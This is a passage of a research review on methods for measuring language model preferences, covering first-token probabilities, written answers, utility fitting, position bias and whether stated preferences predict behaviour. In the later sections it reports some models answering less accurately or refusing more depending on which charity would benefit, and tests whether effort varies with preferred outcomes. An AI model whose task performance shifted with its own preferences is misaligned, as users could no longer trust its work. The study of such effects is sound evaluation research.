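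| Model | Probability of top opener | Probability of 20th opener | Correct with top opener | Correct with 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.773 | 0.000000055 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.974 | 0.0000038 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.995 | 0.00000032 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

Gemma 4 gave its most probable opener about three million times the probability of the 20th, but it solved almost exactly the same share of problems with either. A near-certain first token therefore didn't mean that the answer depended on it. The base version of Gemma 4 31B, which had no chat training, spread its probability more evenly, but its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the top opener to 55.30% with the 20th. So training after the base stage can make a model give a much higher probability to its top opener while making its accuracy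 depend less on which opener is used.

"Nearly flat" fits Gemma 4 better than the other models. For Qwen 3.6, the share of wrong answers rose from 3.6% to 9.9%. On BigMath, a harder set of problems, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 31.04% to 25.38%, a loss of almost a fifth of its correct answers. Results on individual problems can also change when the average barely does, since one opener may help with problems where another fails.

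The experiment supports a limited conclusion about preference. If a model opens with "Well" or "Both" in 99.5% of its answers, that figure measures how certain the model is about its opening word and may have little to do with its choice. In the formula at the start of this section, P(t | x) can be close to 1 for one opener while P(answer A | x, t) is close to one half.

However, different lines of work on a mathematics problem can all reach the same correct solution. Kim and No found that the texts following different openers did differ in meaning, even with the opener removed. A preference question has no correct answer for the texts to converge on, so such differences could lead to different choices. The openers in the experiment also weren't answers, whereas a model that has to begin with "B" has already named an option and may well go on to defend it. Kim and No didn't test how often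 a model would reverse such an answer.

Their procedure would easily extend to preference questions. A researcher could start the model's answer with each of the most likely openers, let the model finish several answers from each, and weight the resulting choices by the openers' probabilities. This would estimate the full sum in the formula and show how much of the final preference the option letters account for.

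### Selecting a reply and writing one

In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), the answers that models select, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, also differ from the answers they write. PairPref tests whether an assistant applies a user's preference in the right situations, so it concerns the user's preferences rather than the model's. Each of its 1,227 pairs combines one preference and one request with two situations, and the preference is a good guide in only one of them.

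In one example, the user's stored preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand and nothing else, and the request is for advice on what to buy at a market stall. In the first situation, the user has enough credit for anything on offer. In the second, the user has only enough for the house drip coffee from the self-serve urn. When choosing among four ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the pour-over in the first situation and the drip coffee in the second, which is the intended pattern. When it wrote its own reply to the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and walk to another coffee shop later.

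Lu and colleagues ran both tasks with eight models. They counted a selection as successful if the model chose the reply that follows the preference in the first situation and a relevant reply that doesn't follow it in the second. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether each written reply relied on the preference.

| Model | Successful selection in both situations | Preference used in both written replies, all judged pairs | Preference used in both written replies, pairs with successful selection |
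|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 90.1% |

In the last two columns, lower figures are better, because written replies should use the preference in only one of the two situations. If a model wrote better replies on the pairs where it selected correctly, the last column would be clearly lower than the one before it. The two never differ by more than 3.3 percentage points, and the last column is slightly higher for five of the eight models. A correct selection on a given pair is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the same model will overuse the preference when it writes.

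Both written replies were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of judged pairs. Lu and colleagues warn that this rate is not directly comparable with the selection rate because the two tasks are scored differently. They also left out pairs in which a reply offered alternatives without committing to one, and some of those replies may have been sensible. These exclusions alone can't explain the result. For Claude Opus 5, counting every excluded pair as free of overuse would still leave the share of pairs with overuse at about 77%.

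The automatic judge is a more serious source of uncertainty, since nobody checked its verdicts on the written replies against human ones. Its verdicts did depend on the content of the replies. In situations where the stored preference applied, the average use the judge reported for six models fell from between 78 and 88 points out of 100 to between 11 and 16 when Lu and colleagues removed the preference from the prompt. But the judge could still have counted some replies as using the preference when they only touched on the subject.

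Lu and colleagues suggest that ready-made replies help because they show the model the alternative. A lettered question about the model's own preferences does the same, so it may lead the model to choose an option it would never have written on its own, even if the letter probabilities perfectly predict the letter it returns. PairPref recorded the replies the models selected but not their token probabilities, so it gives no estimate of how often first tokens and selected letters differ.

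### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their first token then begins the reasoning, as in Kim and No's experiment, so comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that point reveals little about the choice. The researcher can switch the reasoning off, if the model allows it, or write the beginning of the answer for the model, as Buchanan and Foster did with "I choose Option". Both methods make the letters comparable again, but they measure the choice a model makes without reasoning. Writing the beginning also rules out refusals and openings such as "Sure", however likely they were.

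Reading the letters after the reasoning gives a different quantity. Let r stand for one complete text of reasoning. Then

P(answer A | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P("A" | x, r)

Here the answer letter comes after the reasoning. The reasoning has usually reached a conclusion by then, so P("A" | x, r) tends to be near 0 or 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi saw this when a written explanation made GPT-4o's verdicts almost unanimous. A logit gap at the end of one run would mainly reflect the conclusion already written in that run. To learn whether the model's preference is 60–40 or 95–5, the researcher has to run the reasoning many times and count the conclusions, which loses the main practical advantages of first-token comparison.

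There is evidence that the two conditions give different survey results. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to language models in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. The results differed significantly depending on whether the models answered immediately or reasoned first, and on whether the most likely token was taken or the answer was sampled. Depending on the setup, the same method could overestimate or underestimate how closely the models' values resemble people's. Buchanan and Foster's small check on portfolios also suggested that the two conditions give different results.

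Reasoning doesn't necessarily make an answer less dependent on the format, and in that check it made position bias stronger. In *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) also cite earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which prompts that asked for reasoning failed to remove the bias towards particular option labels. So we can't assume that the answer after reasoning is the model's true preference and the immediate answer a distortion of it. The two answers are choices made under different conditions, and which one matters depends on how people will use the model.

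### Errors in grading written answers

Defenders of token probabilities can object that written answers need a grader, and graders make mistakes. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that searching the text was 55% accurate overall, but it was right for 72% of the answers by Llama 2 13B and only 25% of those by Llama 2 7B. A study that relied on this search could have reported a difference in how the two models phrase their answers as a difference in opinion.

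The trained classifier was much better, with 98.8% accuracy on the 7B model's answers. Its test set had only about 83 answers from each model, so it made one error. Even if its true error rate were five times as high, classifier errors could account for only about six percentage points of the 66.2% disagreement.

A classifier that labels one kind of answer accurately may be less accurate on another. When Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on the opinion answers and tested it on answers to MMLU, it was right 97% of the time on average, but only 87.5% on Llama 2's answers to questions with the three extra options. Some answers also don't fit a single category. One model, asked how other countries view the United States, answered that it would be "a little more positively" or "a lot more positively". Wang, Ma and colleagues accepted either label as correct for such answers, so the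 label shows one clear choice even though the model gave two.

The strongest evidence cited in favour of probabilities concerns whole strings. According to Didenko and colleagues, Shen and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to ten models and found label bias and unstable answers with every scoring method. Sequence perplexity was the least unstable, contrary to earlier work that favoured free text. The description fits *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), which used 206 questions from the survey's seventh wave and concentrated on models with instruction training. The option with the lowest perplexity has the highest mean log probability per token, so this method scores whole strings and normalises for length. The finding supports considering probabilities alongside written answers, but not reading only the first token. A stable score also isn't necessarily correct. Option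 wordings that are common in the training data would have low perplexity under almost any prompt, so their scores would be very stable without measuring an opinion.

Sampling noise may also have put the written answers at a disadvantage. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* drew ten answers per question at temperature 1. If a model chooses an option half of the time, that option's share of ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Two prompts can therefore seem to produce different opinions just by chance. A probability read from the logits doesn't have this noise.

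Disagreements also appear when no grader is involved. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared two readings that both came from token probabilities. One used a multiple-choice question about the probability that a fair die lands on a given face, and the other had the model complete the sentence "The die lands on face". Models from early 2024 could pick 1/6 in the multiple-choice question but strongly favoured the number 1 when they completed the sentence. These models are old now, and the two prompts call for different kinds of answer. Still, the result shows that a model's answer to a question about a subject can conflict with how it continues a text on that subject.

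A written answer may also express no preference. In spot checks for CDEval, an earlier test of cultural values that Didenko and colleagues describe, five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 took neither side. A forced choice on the same questions would have produced a preference every time. Unlike the logit gap, free text can reveal this neutrality if the grader is reliable.

### Thirty answers read by hand

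The check that takes the least compute is to look at the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. It comes from the same forward pass as the two letters' logits, so no written answers are needed. If that token is "Sure", "I" or a space, the model's most likely answer doesn't begin with an option, and the comparison between the letters needs to be checked against written answers.

Even when the most likely first token is an option letter, the model may later qualify or retract that choice, or answer differently when it can write normally. To check this, the researcher can draw 30 questions at random for each model and let it answer in full, with no length limit and no text supplied as the start of its answer. Reading the answers by hand avoids errors from an automated grader. The labels should include "both", "neither" and "refused" as well as the two options.

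The best method is to take the most likely token at every step, as Wang, Ma and colleagues did. At temperature 1, a model that gives A a probability of 80% and B 20% would write B in about a fifth of its answers even if its first-token probabilities predicted its choices perfectly, and the researcher would mistake those answers for mismatches.

If the first-token and full-text answers differ on a share m of all questions, the probability of finding no mismatch in n answers is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 10% and n = 30, this is about 4%, so thirty answers without a mismatch are good evidence that the true rate is below about 10%. At the 66.2% rate found for Llama 2 7B, three answers would almost always include a mismatch. Each model needs its own sample, because the rate fell by a factor of five from the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest.

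The direction of the disagreements matters as well as their number. Suppose five of the 30 written answers differ from the first-token choice. If all five replace a bold option with a cautious one, the first-token results make the model look bolder than its written answers are, and adding more questions won't correct this. If the five go in different directions, they mostly cancel out in an average over many questions, but the result for any single question remains unreliable.

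## Outcomes and dilemmas compared many times over

When a model compares hundreds of outcomes in pairs, its choices can contradict each other in many places, so a researcher can test whether one ranking explains them all. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 chat models and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to reply with only "A" or "B".

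The choice probabilities came from sampled answers, not from token probabilities. In most experiments, each model answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1. Each pair appeared in both orders, giving twenty answers per pair, and an outcome's probability of being preferred was estimated as the share of those answers in which the model chose it.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about them all. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and estimated a value for each outcome. They then added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated values and few comparisons so far, and estimated the values again.

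### Fitting one utility scale

The estimates came from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It is a random utility model like the one Buchanan and Foster used for portfolios, except that the noise follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution. Each outcome's utility has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that outcome x beats outcome y is

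P(x beats y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that receiving $10,000 has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and receiving a car has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The means differ by 0.5, and the square root is √(0.09 + 0.16), which is also 0.5. The language model should therefore choose the money with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. In practice, a program starts from the observed shares and searches for the means and standard deviations that fit them best.

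The standard deviations matter as well as the means. Suppose a third outcome, a job as a fry cook, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The money beats the job only 73% of the time, less often than it beats the car, even though the job has the lowest mean. But the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the standard deviations are, so a Thurstonian model can't reproduce a preference cycle.

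Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs the program had not used, and counted how often the outcome with the higher mean was also the one the language model usually chose. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model, though they show this only in a chart and don't give the figures in the text. Cycles also became rarer, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Three comparisons can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

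These models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The result is still good evidence that their answers followed a ranking, although some of the consistency may come from easy pairs. For example, one outcome is an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and a model doesn't need a detailed system of values to rank that below getting a kayak.

A good fit shows that a ranking exists under one procedure, but not what the ranking is based on. A model that always chose the shorter description would produce no cycles and fit a Thurstonian model almost perfectly, but rewriting the descriptions would change its ranking. Two wordings of a question can also each give a good fit but different utilities. Ministral 3's estimated risk aversion, for example, changed with the wording of the portfolio prompt.

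Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with other prompts, though only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, changed the option labels and placed the question after long software engineering texts. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the original ones. This supports a stable ranking in those two models, but a correlation across such varied outcomes depends mostly on the large differences between them. It can stay high even if many close pairs reverse order, and preference studies are often about close pairs.

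### Several orderings instead of one

Some inconsistencies may follow a pattern that a single ranking can't represent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models pairs of items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which made 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders under four wordings, with or without an instruction to play a role such as a comedian, and labeled the options with random letters. As in *Utility Engineering*, the choices came from sampled answers, and the reasoning models reasoned before choosing.

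The first test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B in 80% of its answers and B over C in 60%. If every item has a fixed value and the same kind of noise affects all items, the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C are further apart than A and B. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from this condition and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets in which one ranking produced all the choices.

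The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order to check that mixing them had not caused the excess. The excess remained statistically significant in all 27 combinations of model and task for which they report it, but its size varied widely. For the choices about whom to sacrifice, the median excess ranged from 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.0002, which is too small to matter.

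The labels may explain part of this excess. According to the published algorithm, Chawla and colleagues drew two letters for each pair and kept each letter with the same item in every wording and both orders. If a model favours "A" over "Q", the item labelled "A" has an advantage in every answer about that pair, even when the order is swapped. The letters and the resulting advantage differ between pairs, so the choices can look inconsistent even if the model has one ranking. They did not run the test separately for fixed labels.

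Their second test is less open to this objection. They fitted a mixture model, in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, chosen at random with fixed weights. Three consistent rankings are enough to produce a cycle:

| Ranking | Weight | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | A | C | C |
| Share of answers | | A wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | C wins 2/3 |

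Chawla and colleagues left out all the answers for one fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. They did this five times, leaving out each pair once. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and on whom to sacrifice. An advantage due to a pair's random letters could not improve predictions for pairs left out of the fitting, so these gains are better evidence of several rankings than the transitivity test is.

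The number of rankings depended on the model and the task. Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of rankings, which equals 1 when one ranking has all the weight. For the sacrifice task, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek figure is close to the maximum of five, and in tests on simulated data the method became less accurate with five rankings. One ranking was enough in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task. These included Gemma 4's choices about whom to sacrifice, which had failed the transitivity test, so failing that test does not prove that there are several rankings.

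Several rankings do not prove that a model has several value systems. It took about three rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, came third in two of them and 41st in the one with the most weight. This is a persistent confusion about Denver rather than a difference in values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and do not identify a mechanism inside the model.

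They present their results as evidence against the single ranking in *Utility Engineering*, but their tests do not quite apply to that model. The transitivity condition and the baseline in the prediction test both assume equal noise for all items, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. The money, the car and the job in the worked example violate the transitivity condition while following a single ranking. However, a Thurstonian model cannot accommodate a true cycle, and GPT-OSS 20B produced one. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

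First-token odds of 60 to 40 on one question could therefore reflect a slight preference within one ranking, or two firm rankings that disagree about this pair and have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Both produce the same two token probabilities, so distinguishing them requires looking at the model's choices within other pairs.

### A model that always picks the first option

All three of these procedures average over both orders, which creates a problem of its own. If a model always picks the first option, X wins every time it comes first and never when it comes second:

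average share for X = ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5

An indifferent model that picks X half the time in either order would get the same score. Averaging removes the position bias from the result, but it also removes the only sign that position determined the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues think 50% is the right score for such a model. They argue that models express indifference by always answering with the same letter when the prompt doesn't allow them to state it directly. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate on new pairs.

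The pattern fits indifference, but it equally fits a position bias added to a weak preference. The bias would then determine the answer when the two options are close in value, and the preference would determine it when they are far apart. Suppose a model favours X by 1 logit and the first position by 6. The logit gap in favour of X is 7 when X comes first and −5 when it comes second, so its probability is 99.9% in the first order and 0.7% in the second. The average probability is 50.3%, too close to 50% to distinguish from indifference with twenty or even a hundred answers. Averaging the two logit gaps instead gives 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1 for X.

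Reading the logits therefore preserves a preference that is lost when the answers are averaged. But this depends on the bias being equally large in both orders, which the mirrored correction for portfolios also assumes. If the bias were 6 in the first order and 8 in the second, the gaps would be 7 and −7, and averaging them would lose the preference too.

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no correct answer, mostly set in workplaces, and collected 20 one-letter answers for each order of the options. In a dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so averaging the two orders gave exactly 50% and hid the bias completely. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped, and chose the same side of the dilemma 93% of the time.

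Won and colleagues compared models with an index of how firmly each takes sides. It is 0 if both sides of every dilemma average 50%, and 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma. They also counted the dilemmas on which a model mostly gave the same letter in both orders, which they call position lock. With 20 answers per order, a model answering at random would do this on 34% of dilemmas, or about 6 of the 18.

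DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest index, 0.06, and was locked on all 18 dilemmas. Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and was locked on 11. Both counts are higher than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 and was locked on 9, which chance could explain. On the seven dilemmas where Opus was not locked, its index was 0.62, so its low overall score does not show that it had no view.

### Access route and prompt language

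The software between the researcher and the model can change these results. Won and colleagues first ran the Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, and DeepSeek through a general program for running agents. They then repeated the questions directly through the providers' APIs, and again with reasoning switched on. "Locked" is the share of the 18 dilemmas that showed position lock.

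| Model | Index, first program | Index, direct | Index, with reasoning | Locked, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 61%, 39%, 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 50%, 28%, 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 6%, 11%, 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | none | 0.63 | 100%, none, 22% |

DeepSeek has no middle result because it returned empty answers when reasoning was off. Almost all of Opus's increase came from the change of program, with reasoning off both times. A hidden system prompt, the standing instructions that a program sends before the user's question, may be partly responsible. When Won and colleagues added a typical agent's system prompt to direct requests, Opus's choice shares moved by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet's by 13. This did not reproduce the results from Claude Code, so the exact cause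 remains unknown.

The effect of changing the program can also vary for the same model. GPT-5.5's choice shares moved by less than one point between its first program and direct access, but by 25 points through a third program.

Opus still took sides less firmly than Haiku in all three conditions, even though its own index almost doubled. Won and colleagues also found this order when they translated the Korean questions into English. They conclude that language changes the levels but leaves the relations between models intact. Their figures for all eight models tested in both languages are less reassuring:

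| Model | Index, Korean | Index, English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Grok 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3. Many of the scores are within a few hundredths of each other, so small changes can reorder them, but GPT-5.4 rose from seventh place to second with a larger gain of 0.16. Won and colleagues write that Opus remained the lowest of the four Claude models in English, but Sonnet scored slightly lower, at 0.81 compared with 0.82 for Opus. Opus scoring below Haiku is the only ordering that clearly held.

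Comparing which side models take is safer than comparing how firmly they take it, because a locked model averages about 50% and so cannot appear to disagree strongly with another. GPT-5.5 and Grok 3 took opposite sides on ten of the 18 dilemmas, each by more than 10 percentage points. But every model changed sides on some dilemmas when the language changed, from two dilemmas for Opus to six for GPT-5.4.

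Position lock still occurs in newer models. Claude Opus 5 was locked on three of the 18 dilemmas in Korean with reasoning on, but on no more than one in English at any reasoning effort Won and colleagues tried. Both counts are lower than expected from an indifferent model, so Opus 5 mostly responded to the content of the options.

The required form of the answer matters too. In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of twelve, which included writing a poem, planning an act of sabotage and doing nothing. They answered both in free text, which another model then classified, and in a structured format that forced them to pick one task. The same tasks rated above and below doing nothing in both formats, but the sizes of the ratings differed, for some tasks by more than sampling error could explain. Both models often refused to choose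 between two harmful tasks in free text, whereas the structured format recorded a preference every time. The ratings pooled five wordings of the question, so they do not show how much the wording alone mattered.

### What to report beside the average

In this invented example, four models have the same average. The figures are the shares of X among valid answers, under two wordings of one question:

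| Model | Wording 1, X first | Wording 1, X second | Wording 2, X first | Wording 2, X second | Average | Mass on the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Has no preference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Changes sides with the wording | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Rarely gives a valid answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

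Reporting each order separately identifies the first model. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items beside every score and comparing it with the share expected by chance. A researcher with access to the logits can report the two gaps themselves, which contain more information. An item would count as locked whether the gaps towards "A" were 0.02 in both orders or 6 in both orders, but a model with the smaller gaps is close to indifferent and one with the larger gaps has a strong bias.

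The spread across wordings identifies the third model. Reporting that spread requires at least the lowest and highest corrected gaps and the number of wordings in which the sign changes. Averaging several prompts can make a comparison between models less noisy, but corrected gaps of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.2 average 0.5, which hides the wording that reverses the preference. The prompt language, the program used to reach the model and the reasoning setting belong in the same report because each moved the results as much as a change of wording might.

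The total probability on the options identifies the fourth model. With sampled answers, the nearest equivalent is the share of valid replies, which can depend on how the model is accessed. Opus 4.8 refused to answer with a single letter in 74 of 720 direct requests but never refused through Claude Code. Counting invalid replies also guards against misreading them. In 26 replies to one dilemma, Haiku declined to choose, sometimes explaining that it could not reduce the choice to A or B. The first program that Won and colleagues used to read the answers took a letter from such explanations and counted it as a choice. This made Haiku look locked on that dilemma, although only 13 of its replies contained a valid answer.

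## Whether elicited preferences predict behaviour

Researchers test whether a forced choice predicts what a model does during other tasks by measuring a preference with one set of prompts and looking for its effects in another. Most of these studies recorded the choices that models wrote out rather than first-token probabilities. Their results apply to first-token probabilities only where the more likely token matches the answer the model would write.

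### Advice, refusals and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models from two providers on 72 entities that could receive donations. They did not name the models or the entities. Each model saw all 2,556 pairs of entities five times, in alternating order, and had to write the name of the one with "the most positive impact on the world". The researchers turned the wins into ratings, then checked the ratings by having each model rank 36 of the entities in a single list. Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

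They then looked for the same ranking in separate queries that did not mention preferences. In the table, a positive number means that a model did more for the entities it preferred.

| Behaviour | Spearman's rho with the preference ranking |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to give money to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Willingness to give donation advice at all | 0.57 to 0.83 |
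| Accuracy on 9,427 reading questions | 0.64, 0.55, 0.15, −0.10 and −0.24 |
| Willingness to answer reading questions | 0.69, 0.23 and −0.54 (two models never refused) |

The advice results are the strongest and the least surprising. Asking where to donate is more or less asking which entity does the most good, and the preference question was about the same thing. The prompt for dividing the $100,000 even included an instruction to give more to the more useful entities. A correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the model's judgement stays consistent when the question is reworded. This still matters because users receive advice that follows a ranking they have never seen.

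Refusals are better evidence because the preference question did not ask about them. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts a model needed before it named one of the two entities, up to a limit of 100. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked low, and a pair of low-ranked entities took more attempts than the separate effects would predict. But the ratings explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in attempts. An entity's reputation for controversy might also both lower its rating and provoke refusals, so the correlation does not prove that the preference caused the refusals.

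To measure preferences, Slama and colleagues had to suppress refusals. They made the models begin with a statement of compliance and repeated a query up to 100 times until they got a valid answer. A forced choice therefore removes some of the refusals that might reveal a preference to an ordinary user.

The reading questions tested whether a model answers more accurately when a cause it favours would benefit. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a named entity if the model answered correctly. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred. Another tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, and this result reached significance on a second set of questions. The model with a rank correlation of 0.64 between preference and accuracy improved only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. Rank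 correlation measures only order, and with thousands of questions for each entity, even tiny differences in accuracy can produce a stable order.

Slama and colleagues found no significant difference between each model's five most preferred and five least preferred entities on longer tasks, in which the models could run programs and search the web. They warn that the test could have missed small effects. Each model did 800 runs of the computer security tasks, 400 for each group of entities. If the runs were independent and the success rate were 80%, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. An effect of half a percentage point, like the one on the reading questions, would be too small to detect.

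Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks in which differences in effort could show more clearly. They too used written choices, at temperature 0, to fit a utility scale for each of seven models. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, sorted by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted scales predicted 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Three other models, which were not told about the funding, compared text written for a high-ranked outcome with text written for a low-ranked one.

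| Difference between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons | Winner counted |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | High-ranked outcome |
| With or without an appeal to try hard | 76.8% | Appeal to try hard |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | "World-class" writer |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% | Harmful outcome |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is compatible with no effect. The judges also declared more than half of these comparisons a tie. Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays reliably increased the effect. The other rows rule out the simplest explanations, that the judges could not detect better writing or that the models were already writing as well as they could.

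The models were prompted to leave the sponsor out of the text and focus solely on the topic, which may have weakened the promise. But under the same competition framing, they wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, so they did not simply ignore what their success would pay for.

A preference can exist without affecting effort. A conscientious translator works as carefully for a client she dislikes as for one she likes. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have a similar effect. If so, the models' preferences could emerge where helpfulness doesn't settle what to do. The other explanation they offer is that the rankings are learned associations with little effect on behaviour. The results fit the first explanation fairly well, since the rankings predicted behaviour best when a user left the choice of recipient to the model, and worst when the task had its own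 standard of success. But the results don't rule out the second, because associations learned from text could shape advice about charities just as easily.

### When the model may answer "it depends"

A second paper called *Mind the Gap*, by Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), compares what 24 models choose in the abstract with what they choose in particular situations. For the abstract questions, the models chose which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority when they conflict. The situations were 3,000 dilemmas in which the model imagined, for example, that it was monitoring a clinical trial. Each possible action stood for one or more of 16 values. The models wrote their answers at temperature 0, and GPT-4o mini sorted them.

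Mahajan and colleagues call the abstract answers stated preferences and the choices in dilemmas revealed ones. Both are answers to hypothetical questions, so the comparison is between two kinds of choice and not between a choice and an action. They varied whether the model could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended:

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings of values |
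|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can produce a high correlation in one condition and a low one in another because the rankings exclude neutral answers. The abstract questions compared each value with the other 15 in both orders and under five wordings, which makes 150 answers per value. If half are neutral, about 75 remain. Neutral answers tend to remove the comparisons in which the model had little basis for choosing, where a forced answer might depend on the wording or the order. For example, suppose a model ranks truthfulness far above creativity but has no view on privacy against justice. Forcing it to choose between privacy and justice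 adds noise to the ranking, which a neutral answer avoids.

Neutral answers can leave very few dilemmas from which to rank a model's values. Mahajan and colleagues left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just below that limit would take a side in only about 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas, which is far too few to rank 16 values. If two rankings of 16 items are unrelated, Spearman's rho has a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26, so values such as −0.2 will often occur by chance. The remaining dilemmas are also unusual, since something about them made the model take a side when it normally would not.

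The correlation of 0.7 means that a model's firmer abstract priorities predict what it picks in a dilemma when it has to pick. The correlation near zero mostly means that the model declined to choose, not that it acted against its stated values. Its neutrality rate describes this behaviour better than a ranking based on the choices it did make.

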